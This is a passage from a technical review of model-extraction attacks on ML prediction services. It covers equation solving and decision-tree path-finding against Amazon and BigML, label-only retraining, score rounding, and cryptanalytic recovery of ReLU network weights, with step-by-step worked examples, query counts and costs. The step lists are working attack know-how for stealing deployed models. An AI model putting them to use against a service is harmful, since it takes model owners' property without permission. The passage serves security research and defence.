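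| Neural network | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

One query per unknown is more than a softmax model requires. Dividing one score by another cancels the denominator they share, which leaves a linear equation:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + βᵢ − βⱼ

The differences between the classes' weights determine every score, so in principle d + 1 exact answers are enough to recover them for any number of classes, or 106 queries for the census model. The small errors at 265 queries therefore probably come from the numerical search rather than a lack of information.

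The network's errors probably have a similar cause. Its five scores add up to one, so each answer supplies four independent equations. Even 1,112 queries give twice as many equations as unknowns, yet the surrogate disagrees with the target on almost 6% of random inputs. Extra queries seem to help the search avoid bad solutions. Across all the multiclass data sets, extracting networks of this kind took an average of 5,410 queries for a fidelity above 99.9%, and 54,100 for agreement on every tested input.

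The attacker also benefits from knowing what type of model the target is. Tramèr and colleagues copied the softmax model with 100% fidelity using a softmax surrogate and 530 queries, but reached only 99.5% with 5,300 queries when the surrogate was a network with 1,000 hidden units. An attacker who is unsure of the type can record one set of answers and train several types of surrogate on it, so a wrong first guess need not require extra queries.

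Extracting a model can also save queries in a later attack. A previously published attack could reconstruct people's faces from the scores of a softmax model that recognised 40 people from photographs. It needed about 20,600 queries per face, so reconstructing all 40 would have taken about 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues extracted the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from their copy, without querying the target again.

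### Following the paths of a decision tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees because a tree divides inputs into regions, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same label and score. A small change to an input usually leaves the output the same, but the output jumps if the change moves the input into another leaf.

Tramèr and colleagues exploit these jumps in their path-finding attack, which uses the label and score together to identify the leaf. The attack works best when every leaf has a different pair, but in some trees many leaves share the same pair. Their example is a tree with two features, size (from 0 to 100) and colour.

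1. The attacker sends a red item of size 50 and records the identifier of its leaf, leaf 2.
2. Keeping the colour red, the attacker sends sizes 0 and 100. The answers come from leaf 1 and leaf 5, so the tree must split on size on both sides of 50. Bisection finds the splits at 40 and 60. Leaf 2 therefore requires a size above 40 and at most 60.
3. Keeping the size at 50, the attacker tries the other colours. They all lead to other leaves, so leaf 2 also requires the colour red.
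4. Each new leaf provides a starting input for another round. The attack ends when it has explored every leaf it has found.

Finding one split to within 0.001 takes about 17 queries when the feature runs from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the total grows with the square of the number of leaves, because the attacker may have to find the same splits again from each leaf.

Path-finding resembles line search, but it looks for the borders between leaves, including those where the predicted class stays the same. Unique identifiers help because, when only one feature varies, each leaf covers a single unbroken interval of its values. If both ends of an interval have the same identifier, the attacker knows that no split lies between them. Equal labels don't rule out a split, since a region with another label may lie in between. The best label-only method that Tramèr and colleagues knew of works only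 for yes-or-no features, and its query count can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

BigML also answered queries with missing features. If a split in the tree used a feature that the attacker had left blank, BigML stopped there and returned the label and score stored at that point. The attacker could therefore send an empty input to reach the top of the tree, find the first split, and work down one level at a time. BigML listed the features it had used along the way.

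The table below compares the two versions of the attack on six trees from BigML's public gallery. The researchers ran these tests on downloaded copies, using only the information the online service would have returned. They measured fidelity on test data.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete inputs: queries | Fidelity | Partial inputs: queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
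| IRS tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| GSS survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% | 2,752 | 100% |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13% | 4,081 | 99.81% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |

Partial inputs reduced the number of queries for every tree except the steak survey's, which has 193 leaves but only 28 identifiers. On that tree, the attack with complete inputs used fewer queries because it wrongly treated new leaves as ones it had already found and stopped before copying the whole tree.

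The spam tree also shows that random inputs can be a poor test of fidelity. The surrogate built from complete inputs agreed with the target on 100.00% of random inputs but on only 87.20% of real test emails. The random inputs must have rarely reached the leaves that the attack had failed to find.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, describe path-finding as the only earlier attack that recovers a decision tree's exact function. It does not work on random forests, which combine the answers of many trees, because a forest's answer doesn't identify a single leaf. The attack that Khouna and colleagues propose needs far fewer queries than path-finding, but it requires a service that explains its decisions.

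### The runs on Amazon and BigML

An attacker targeting a live service may also have to work out how the service prepares its inputs. Amazon used logistic regression, but by default it first divided each numeric feature into bins holding equal numbers of training examples and gave each bin its own weight. An age of 37, for instance, might count only as "between 35 and 41".

Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of these bins by line search, since the score changes only when a feature's value moves into another bin. They then solved for the weights. Amazon made this easier by treating a missing feature as zero in all its bins, so they could fill in one feature at a time and measure its weights separately.

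Every run in the table produced a surrogate that matched the target on all tested inputs. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. BigML's minimum price was $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription, but a model's owner could charge more. The BigML prices below are calculated from these minimums.

| Service | Data set | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Circles | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
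| Amazon | Iris | 644 | 68 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Digits, without bins | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Adult census | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML | German credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds | $0.12 to $5.75 |
| BigML | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | $0.40 to $20 |

The digits model has ten classes and 64 features, so the 650 queries are exactly one per unknown. The query counts for the other Amazon runs include the queries used to find the bins. Waiting for answers took nearly all the time, at about 0.1 seconds per query at Amazon and 0.5 seconds at BigML.

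### Hiding the scores

If the service returns only labels, the attacker loses both the equations and the leaf identifiers. Tramèr and colleagues tried Lowd and Meek's line search on the linear models, and compared it with three ways of training a surrogate on labelled inputs:

- Uniform retraining: the attacker sends random inputs and trains the surrogate on the labels.
- Line-search retraining: the attacker uses line searches to find inputs close to the target's boundary, then trains the surrogate on all the inputs queried along the way.
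- Adaptive retraining: the attacker trains a first surrogate on random inputs, then queries inputs on the surrogate's own boundary and retrains it with the new labels. This repeats until the budget runs out.

Line-search retraining and adaptive retraining both rely on boundary queries. A line search may use a dozen queries to locate one point on the target's boundary, while adaptive retraining can send each of those queries to a different place, although its estimate of the boundary may be wrong.

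For the linear models, adaptive retraining was the best of the three retraining strategies and uniform retraining clearly the worst. Adaptive retraining reached over 99% fidelity with 827 queries on average, or about 20 per unknown. Lowd and Meek's attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, which is 50 times as many as equation solving needed. At low budgets, Lowd and Meek's attack did worse than adaptive retraining, probably because it measures one weight at a time and gives no information about the features it has not reached. Once the budget covered a line search for every feature, it became the most efficient label-only attack.

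Lowd and Meek's attack also requires direct control of the features. If the service itself converts categories into features, the attacker cannot vary those features freely and the line searches fail. Adaptive retraining worked about as well with this restriction as without it.

Softmax models took more queries to copy. Reaching a fidelity above 99.9% required 100 queries per unknown, or 26,000 on average and 65,000 for the digits model. Equation solving had done as well or better with a hundredth of the queries. Adaptive retraining was again the best strategy, but line-search retraining was no better than random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that line-search retraining did poorly because it had to divide its searches among several boundaries. With ten classes, for example, there are up to 45 pairs of classes to separate.

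For neural networks, the boundary-query strategies, line-search and adaptive retraining, did little better than random inputs at the budgets tested. With 108,200 queries on average, again 100 per unknown, fidelity was 99.16% on test data and 98.24% on random inputs. The target's curved boundary may partly explain the small benefit, since the attacker needs many points to trace it and can infer little about its course elsewhere from a label in one place.

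But a curved boundary does not always cancel the advantage. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked support vector machines with a radial kernel, which classify an input by its closeness to selected training examples and can have strongly curved boundaries. Adaptive retraining was the best strategy for these too, reaching a fidelity above 99% with about 2,050 queries on average. These targets had only two classes, whereas the networks had at least three and many more parameters. The experiments don't separate the effects of these factors, and results from networks with 20 hidden units may not hold for the much larger networks in later tests of hiding confidence scores.

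The table lists the average query counts, with prices at Amazon's rate. Amazon did not offer neural networks through this service, so the prices in that row are only for comparison.

| Target | With scores | Price | Labels only | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 queries, 100% fidelity | under $0.01 | 827 queries, over 99% | $0.08 |
| Softmax | 260 queries, 100% | $0.03 | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% | $2.60 |
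| Neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | $0.54 | 108,200 queries, about 99% | $10.82 |

Hiding the scores thus multiplied the number of queries by 20 to 100, but the attacks remained cheap. It therefore does little for an owner who relies on the price of queries to deter attackers. It helps more if the owner limits or monitors queries, because 26,000 requests from one customer are easier to notice than 260. For neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues doubt that the attack would cost less than paying for predictions.

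Tramèr et al. (2016) did not test label-only attacks on decision trees. They expected retraining to work badly for trees because the usual training methods choose each split greedily, without checking whether another choice would give a better tree overall.

### Rounding the scores

A service that needs to give customers some idea of its confidence can round the scores instead of hiding them. BigML already reported scores to five decimal places, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

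Tramèr and colleagues repeated the equation-solving attack on softmax models with confidence scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but even with two decimals it did far better than adaptive retraining on labels with the same query budget.

Rounding the confidence scores protected some decision trees better, because it can give different leaves the same identifier. For two of the trees, rounding did not help until the scores had only two decimals. For the other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to seriously hinder the attack.

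The slope of the sigmoid explains why rounded scores remain so useful against logistic models. For a logit z, the slope is

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

The logistic function is steepest at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. At p = 0.99 the slope is only 0.0099, so the logit can change a lot before the rounded score changes.

If the service returns 0.50, the true score lies between 0.495 and 0.505, and the logit between −0.02 and 0.02, a range of 0.04. If it returns 0.99, the true score lies between 0.985 and 0.995, and the logit between 4.18 and 5.29, a range of about 1.1. The table gives the width of the logit range for several scores.

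| Score returned | Two decimals | Three decimals | Five decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.00011 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

When a service rounds scores to two decimals, a query at the decision boundary determines the logit about 28 times more precisely than a query that scores 0.99. An attacker who receives a score of 1.00 learns only that the logit is above 5.29, which is not much more than the label alone would reveal. So boundary queries can help even when the service returns scores, provided it rounds them.

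A confidence score reported to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a two-class label. But if nearly every score is 0.00 or 1.00, the attacker learns little more than the labels. Inputs near the decision boundary produce more varied scores.

An attacker could exploit this in two steps. The first d + 1 queries give rough weights, which the attacker then uses to choose a second set of inputs with predicted scores near 0.5. Spreading these inputs as far apart as possible along the boundary reduces the effect of small logit errors on the weights. At least one input should have a score clearly different from 0.5, because if every logit were zero, the equations would determine where the boundary lies but not how quickly the scores change around it.

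For a model with 40 features, this would take 82 queries, a tenth of what adaptive retraining needed with labels alone. The estimate is based on the slope, not an experiment, and the attacker might need more rounds if most of the first scores were 0.00 or 1.00. Tramèr and colleagues did not target the boundary in their equation-solving attacks, so their rounding test may understate what an attacker can achieve.

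### What the services return now

The Amazon attack is now mainly of historical interest. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning*, Amazon no longer updates the service or accepts new users, and directs customers to its successor, SageMaker AI. The price of $0.0001 per prediction dates from the old service's launch, when Amazon also charged for reserved memory, as App Developer Magazine's *New AWS Amazon Machine Learning Platform Takes on IBM's Watson* reported.

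Existing users of Amazon's old service still get scores. According to AWS's *Generating and Interpreting Predictions*, a model with two classes returns a label and the raw score from a logistic regression, and a model with more classes returns a score for each class. The score in AWS's sample response for a single prediction has nine decimal places, which is more than enough precision for an equation-solving attack.

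The output of SageMaker AI depends on the tool. Autopilot, which builds models automatically, returns only the predicted label by default, according to AWS's *Configure inference output in generated containers*. The owner can add the probability of one class or of all classes. AWS introduced this option in June 2020 so that customers could evaluate their models better and choose their own cut-off between classes. Hiding the scores prevents honest customers from doing either. SageMaker's linear learner returns a score with the label, according to AWS's *Linear learner response formats*. An owner who passes these responses on unchanged gives an attacker the scores needed for equation-solving attacks.

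BigML has kept more of the features that the 2016 attacks used. It returns a confidence value or a probability with each single prediction, though its batch files omit both by default. If an input lacks a feature that the tree needs, the user can still request the prediction stored at the last node the input reached, which the top-down version of path-finding requires. Since January 2018, BigML has also offered class probabilities alongside its older, more conservative confidence values.

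The 2016 prices are a poor guide to what an attack on BigML would cost today, since the company now sells subscriptions and offers a free 14-day trial, according to its *Machine Learning for Everyone*. Users can also download models and run them on their own machines, according to BigML's *Local Resources*. Extraction therefore matters only for models that their owners let others query but not download.

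## Recovering the weights of small neural networks

The numerical search that Tramèr and colleagues used on small neural networks can stop at an approximate solution. Cryptographers have since developed attacks that calculate the weights directly, one neuron at a time. The goal is functionally equivalent extraction, and most of these attacks work on ReLU networks, whose neurons are on when their output is positive and off when it is zero.

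A ReLU network is piecewise linear. While no neuron switches on or off, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, as in the linear spam filter. When a neuron switches, the weights change, so a graph of the output along a straight line has a kink at that point. The inputs at which a neuron switches form its switching surface. For a neuron in the first layer, this surface is flat, and its orientation depends only on the neuron's weights. An attacker who locates the surface can therefore work out the weights up to a common factor.

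### Finding the kinks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated extraction as cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. Many ciphers, like neural networks, alternate between linear steps that use secret numbers and nonlinear steps that are publicly known. An attacker can learn the secret numbers in both cases by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs.

Their attack needs the raw outputs, such as the logits. An invented network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output shows how it works:

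f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 3) + 4

The attacker knows that there are two hidden neurons but none of the numbers.

1. Find the kinks. The attacker sets x₂ to 0 and varies x₁ from 0 to 4. Near 0 the output follows the line x₁ + 1, and near 4 it follows 2x₁ + 2. With a single kink, these two lines would meet at it, but they meet at x₁ = −1, outside the range. The attacker therefore splits the range at 2, where the output follows 3x₁ − 1. This line meets the other two at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 3. Queries there return 2 and 8, as the lines predict, so the kinks are at (1, 0) and (3, 0).

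2. Measure the change of slope. At a kink x, the attacker queries x itself and two points a small distance ε away, in opposite directions Δ and −Δ, and calculates

   [f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = g · |w · Δ|

Here w is the neuron's weight vector and g is the neuron's effect on the output. The other neurons cancel out because their contributions on the two sides are equal and opposite.

| Direction Δ | Change of slope at (1, 0) | Change of slope at (3, 0) |
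|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 0 |

The neuron at (1, 0) reacts twice as strongly to x₂ as to x₁. Its two weights have the same sign, because the diagonal change is 2 + 4 = 6, and with opposite signs it would be 2. The neuron at (3, 0) has weights of equal size that cancel along the diagonal, so they have opposite signs. The two weight vectors are therefore proportional to (1, 2) and (1, −1), and the switching surfaces are the lines x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = 3.

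3. Fix the signs. The attacker still doesn't know on which side of its line each neuron is on. Moving from (1, 0) in the direction (1, 1) leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so only the first neuron can react. A step of 0.1 forwards raises the output from 2 to 2.6, while a step backwards leaves it at 2. The first neuron is therefore on where x₁ + 2x₂ > 1. The same test at (3, 0), in the direction (2, −1), shows that the second neuron is off where x₁ − x₂ > 3.

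4. Solve for the rest. The output is now a linear function of two known neuron values, so three more queries give the outgoing weights 2 and −1 and the constant 4, by equation solving.

An attacker who can see the network's raw outputs needs to find the inputs where those outputs have kinks. These inputs can be anywhere in the input space, so the queries don't have to be near a decision boundary.

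### Deeper layers, signs and query counts

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the second layer as the new first one. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as peeling off a layer. The formula for the change of slope stays almost the same, except that Δ becomes the change that a small step in the input causes in the last known layer. At any one kink, many neurons in that layer are off and give no information about the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine measurements from several kinks of the same neuron.

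The signs are harder to find in deeper layers, where the attacker can rarely change one neuron without changing the others. There, the 2020 attack had to try combinations of signs, and each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) summarises a faster method that Canales-Martínez and colleagues found in 2024. Starting at a kink, the attacker moves the input in the direction that affects the neuron most. The output tends to change faster on the side where the neuron is on, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many kinks to determine the sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues demonstrated this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters.

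The largest network in the 2020 abstract had 100,000 parameters and recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set. Carlini and colleagues extracted it in under an hour with 2^21.5 (about 3 million) queries, or about 30 per parameter. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most 2^−25 (about 0.00000003) on any input. A network with 4,000 parameters took about 370,000 queries, or about 90 per parameter. Both extractions took far more queries per parameter than a logistic regression needs, but a hundredth of what earlier attacks on networks had used.

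The attacks also rely on outputs with 64-bit precision. Rounding the outputs would severely reduce the attacks' accuracy, because they divide a tiny difference between outputs by a small step. Suppose a service rounds its outputs to five decimals and the attacker uses a step of 0.001. The four rounding errors in the formula can add up to 0.00002, which makes the estimated change of slope wrong by up to 0.02. A longer step would reduce this error but might cross another kink.

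Until recently, almost all these attacks also assumed that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Shen and colleagues removed this assumption for fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. They run part of the attack assuming that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on. If the guess is too low, both steps of the sign test change the output. If it is right, exactly one does. If it is too high, the weights they calculate for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron. They extracted a wide range of networks, so keeping the architecture secret is not a reliable defence. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture.

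### Bends in the decision boundary

If the service returns only hard labels, the attacker can no longer detect the kinks, because a changing input may cross many switching surfaces while its label stays "dog". The attacker can detect only a change of label, so the attack depends on queries near the decision boundary.

The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and it bends where it meets a neuron's switching surface. Suppose the two-neuron network now answers "yes" if f > 2 and "no" otherwise. Its decision boundary follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 where x₂ is positive and the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 where x₂ is negative. It bends at (1, 0), which lies on the first neuron's switching line. By following the boundary, the attacker finds the same kink as before using only the yes/no answers.

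In this example, the boundary's one bend gives the attacker only one point on the first neuron's switching line, which isn't enough to find the line's direction. The boundary never meets the second neuron's switching line, x₁ − x₂ = 3, so the attacker cannot learn from labels where that neuron switches. This doesn't matter if the attacker only wants a copy that returns the same labels, because that switch never changes a label.

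In 2024, Yi Chen and colleagues developed the first label-only attack of this kind. It needed exponential time to find the signs, and they tested it on networks with at most four hidden neurons. Later that year, Carlini and colleagues proposed an attack, presented at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt in 2025. They claim that its query count and running time are polynomial, meaning that both grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For a target with d input features, the attack works as follows.

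1. Find the boundary. The attacker takes two random inputs with different labels and bisects between them.
2. Find a second boundary point. The attacker takes a step in a random direction and bisects again. If both points are on the same flat piece, the line through them runs along the boundary.
3. Follow this line until it leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there.
4. Measure the boundary's orientation on both sides of the bend. The attacker takes a small step along one feature, then bisects along another to find the way back to the boundary. The ratio of the two distances gives one component of the orientation, so each side takes about one bisection per feature.
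5. Calculate the crease where the two flat pieces meet. The crease lies within the neuron's switching surface but has one dimension fewer.
6. Group the creases by neuron. With three features, each crease is a line and each first-layer switching surface is a plane. Two creases from the same neuron lie in one plane, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. Creases from different neurons almost never fit in one plane.
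7. Find the sign. The attacker walks along the boundary on both sides of a bend until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. When the neuron under attack is on, it adds to the changes in later layers, so the next bend usually comes sooner on that side. The attacker repeats this at many bends and takes a majority vote.
8. Peel off the layer and continue with the next.

For the vote in step 7, the attacker needs about 1,000 bends to be 99% sure of the sign if the correct side wins only 55% of the time, but about 10 are enough if it wins every time.

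### What the 2025 experiment tested

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a network they had trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Yi Chen and colleagues' attack would have taken on the order of 2^256 steps on this network. The new method recovered the weights, usually to 18 or more bits of precision, and got every sign right. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a machine with 256 processor cores, and recovering the signs took an estimated 8.5 hours.

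However, Carlini and colleagues did not run the complete attack. They calculated the boundary's orientation from the target's real weights, whereas an attacker would have needed thousands of bisections per bend. They skipped grouping the bends, which would have taken weeks, and attacked each layer as if they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly. For the sign test, they also took the bends and the boundary's orientation as given. The experiment therefore shows that the separate steps work, but not how many queries an outsider would need.

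The method also relies on several assumptions about the target and the attacker's access:

- The target is a fully connected ReLU network, and the attacker knows its architecture.
- The service calculates with high precision and accepts any real numbers as inputs. In the sign test, the inputs came from points with values between −5 and 5, although the pixels in the training pictures ranged only from 0 to 1.
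- Every neuron affects the shape of the decision boundary.

The last assumption fails for the second neuron in the two-neuron example. Carlini and colleagues expect such cases to be unlikely in normally trained networks, but they found neurons in their own network that were almost always off. Recovering the weights attached to these neurons took up to millions of bends in the later layers, compared with a few thousand in the early layers.

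### The dispute over polynomial time

A polynomial number of queries is enough only if the attacker can find bends for every neuron without searching too long. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper.

The search for a bend starts from two random inputs. It is likely to find a bend caused by a particular neuron only if that neuron is on for one input and off for the other. If the neuron is on for a share p of inputs, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a neuron that is on half the time but only about 1 in 500 million for one that is off for one input in a billion.

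Ito and colleagues looked for such neurons in 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer. They trained five on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, reaching average accuracies of 94.7% and 84.8%. When the inputs were random noise, the probability that the least changeable neurons in each layer switched fell exponentially with depth. The researchers also collected a million bends and found that each neuron's share of them was closely proportional to 2p(1 − p).

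An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to later layers. A neuron that is always on, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, does contribute, so leaving it out introduces errors into the next layer. However, an attacker who never sees it switch cannot recover its weights. When Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer, collecting more bends reduced the errors in the tenth layer only up to a point. The errors were smaller in wider networks.

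This is strong evidence against a polynomial guarantee for networks of any depth. It does not show that the attack fails on shallow networks, such as Carlini and colleagues' test network, which had only four hidden layers. It also does not prove that every label-only attack needs exponentially many queries, because the experiments cover only one search method, which starts from random inputs. An attacker who could steer inputs towards rare switches might do better.

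Ito and colleagues also propose a way around the problem, which they call cross-layer extraction. A neuron that never switches off acts as a plain weighted sum, so its effect merges with the weights of the next layer. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron is on all along the decision boundary, where it adds x₁ − x₂ − 3 to the output. The attacker can recover this sum without knowing where the neuron switches.

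In a deeper network, the attacker uses bends caused by neurons in the next layer. Each of these neurons gives one weighted mixture of the persistent neurons' weights. With as many different mixtures as there are persistent neurons, the attacker can build replacements that have the same effect on later layers, without recovering the originals. The replacements must not have a ReLU, because the originals' ReLUs had no effect.

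Ito and colleagues tested this on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer. In each case, the method found the right number of neurons and recovered the range of their possible mixtures almost exactly. They stress that the result is theoretical, because they assumed the attacker can locate bends without error.

The goal has also changed slightly, from agreement on every input to very high fidelity on a particular kind of input. The copy matches the target only while the persistent neurons stay on and the dead ones stay off. If each of n such neurons leaves its usual state on at most a fraction ε of these inputs, the copy is correct on at least a fraction 1 − nε of them. With 13 neurons and ε = 0.000001, that is 99.9987%.

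### Faster grouping and a convolutional network

The grouping step that Carlini and colleagues left out compares every pair of bends, and each comparison requires a slow calculation on a large matrix. Chen, Tang and colleagues proposed two faster methods in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (August 2026).

The first method needs only the orientations of the four flat pieces around a pair of bends, whereas the original method processed hundreds of vectors for a layer of ordinary width. The second estimates a neuron's weights, up to scale and sign, from each bend separately. Two bends belong to the same neuron if their estimates point in nearly the same or opposite directions, which takes one short multiplication to check. The estimates become more accurate as the layer gets wider. In a test with 2,000 bends, grouping took about one minute, compared with an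 estimated 847 hours for the original method.

Chen and colleagues then attacked a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using only its labels. They recovered the first layer's weights, up to sign, in about three minutes with 21 million queries. The second layer took 4.2 hours and 1.8 billion queries. In the third layer, they recovered 26 of the 64 neurons with 4.9 billion queries. The faster grouping saves computing time but no queries, because the attacker still has to find just as many bends.

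Chen and colleagues also carried out the first label-only attack on a convolutional network with max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values. They attacked LeNet-5, a small and very old network for recognising digits. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at many places in the picture, so bends from different neurons can reveal the same filter weights. They therefore grouped the bends by filter instead of by neuron. They recovered both convolutional layers in 12.7 hours with 2^30.96 queries, or about 2.1 billion.

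These two layers have only 2,572 parameters. The standard LeNet-5 has about 62,000, most of them in the fully connected layers that follow, which this attack did not recover.

The LeNet-5 attack allows a rare direct comparison between extraction with and without raw outputs. The label-only attack used about 13 times as many queries as an earlier attack on the same two layers with raw outputs, which took 2^27.29 queries (about 164 million). It also recovered the weights more precisely and in less than a third of the time, so the ratio reflects differences between the methods as well as the missing outputs.

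### A complete attack from labels alone

The boundary walk that determines the signs is very difficult without access to the target's weights. Small errors in estimating the boundary's orientation lead the attacker off course or look like new bends, and each walk needs many additional queries. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) replaced the walk with a calculation that requires no further queries.

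A neuron's weights help determine the boundary's orientation only where the neuron is on. The direction perpendicular to the boundary therefore tends to be more closely aligned with those weights on the side where the neuron is on.

In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's weights are (1, 2). The boundary is perpendicular to (1, 1) on one side of the bend and to (1, −1) on the other. The squared cosine of the angle between the weights and each direction, which measures their alignment, is 0.9 for (1, 1) and 0.1 for (1, −1). These values correctly indicate that the neuron is active on the side where the boundary follows x₁ + x₂ = 1.

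A single bend can be misleading in a larger network, so Ito and colleagues combine about 50 per neuron. They also correct for distortion by earlier layers and for neurons with similar weights. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in layers two to five, and an additional check corrected the other four. The boundary walk got 337 right from the same bends, even with access to the target's internal values.

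With this method, Ito and colleagues extracted trained networks using only labels. The networks had 784 inputs, ten classes and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They also had to reject false neurons, some of which came from bends that belonged to later layers and others from flat pieces of the decision boundary that looked like switching surfaces.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Queries | Fidelity on random inputs |
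|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.31, about 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.30, about 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.62, about 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.62, about 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active for at most 1% of random inputs. These missing neurons and small numerical errors may explain some of the disagreements. The fidelity figures come from 100,000 random-noise inputs, so they don't directly measure how often the models agree on pictures of digits or clothes.

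Almost all the queries went into collecting bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. The attacker has to measure the boundary's orientation feature by feature, which takes roughly 170 queries for each of the 784 features on each side of a bend. None of the networks had persistent neurons, so the experiment did not test the cross-layer method for recovering them. It did use the same idea to fill in individual weights that a neuron's own bends could not reveal.

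Carlini and colleagues had recently added a complete label-only attack to their paper. According to Ito and colleagues, its target was an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The hidden weights were not trained, and the designers had adjusted the network so that each neuron was on about half the time. Both choices make the attack easier, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well the attack works on trained networks.

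### How far this is from deployed networks

The table below compares the query counts with the number of parameters recovered. The parameter counts for LeNet-5 and for the two networks with 16 neurons per layer follow from their architectures.

| Target | Answers used | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 2020 | raw outputs | about 100,000 | 3.0 million | 30 |
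| LeNet-5, convolutional layers only | raw outputs | 2,572 | 164 million | 64,000 |
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers only | labels | 2,572 | 2.1 billion | 810,000 |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | labels | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | labels | 14,090 | 106 billion | 7,500,000 |

Adding two layers of 16 neurons increased the number of parameters by only 4% but made the label-only attack take 20 times as much work. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard exact recovery is. Depth matters much more, because the attacker must collect more bends in the decision boundary to find the rare ones that reveal the last weights.

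The attack on the six-layer network would have cost about $10.6 million at the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon once charged, while training a digit classifier of this size from scratch costs almost nothing. Sending the queries one at a time would have taken more than 300 years at 0.1 seconds per answer, the response time of Amazon's service in 2016.

Deployed image classifiers are also much larger. A common size for CIFAR-10 networks is 21 million parameters, about 1,500 times as many as in the six-layer network. Even the network in Carlini and colleagues' 2025 experiment, with nearly a million parameters, classified only 52% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Google's Vision Transformer ViT-H/14 reaches 99.5%, but it is not a stack of fully connected ReLU layers, so the attack does not apply to it directly. Other researchers have extended the raw-output attacks beyond simple ReLU networks,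 to further activation functions and types of pooling.

A service's input format can also prevent the attack. An ordinary image file stores each colour value of a pixel as one of 256 levels, so bisection cannot use steps smaller than one level, which is far too coarse to measure a boundary's orientation precisely. An attacker who wants to copy a large image classifier therefore has to train a surrogate on the target's answers, and the two will disagree on some inputs.

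## Classifiers that explain a refusal by showing the nearest accepted case

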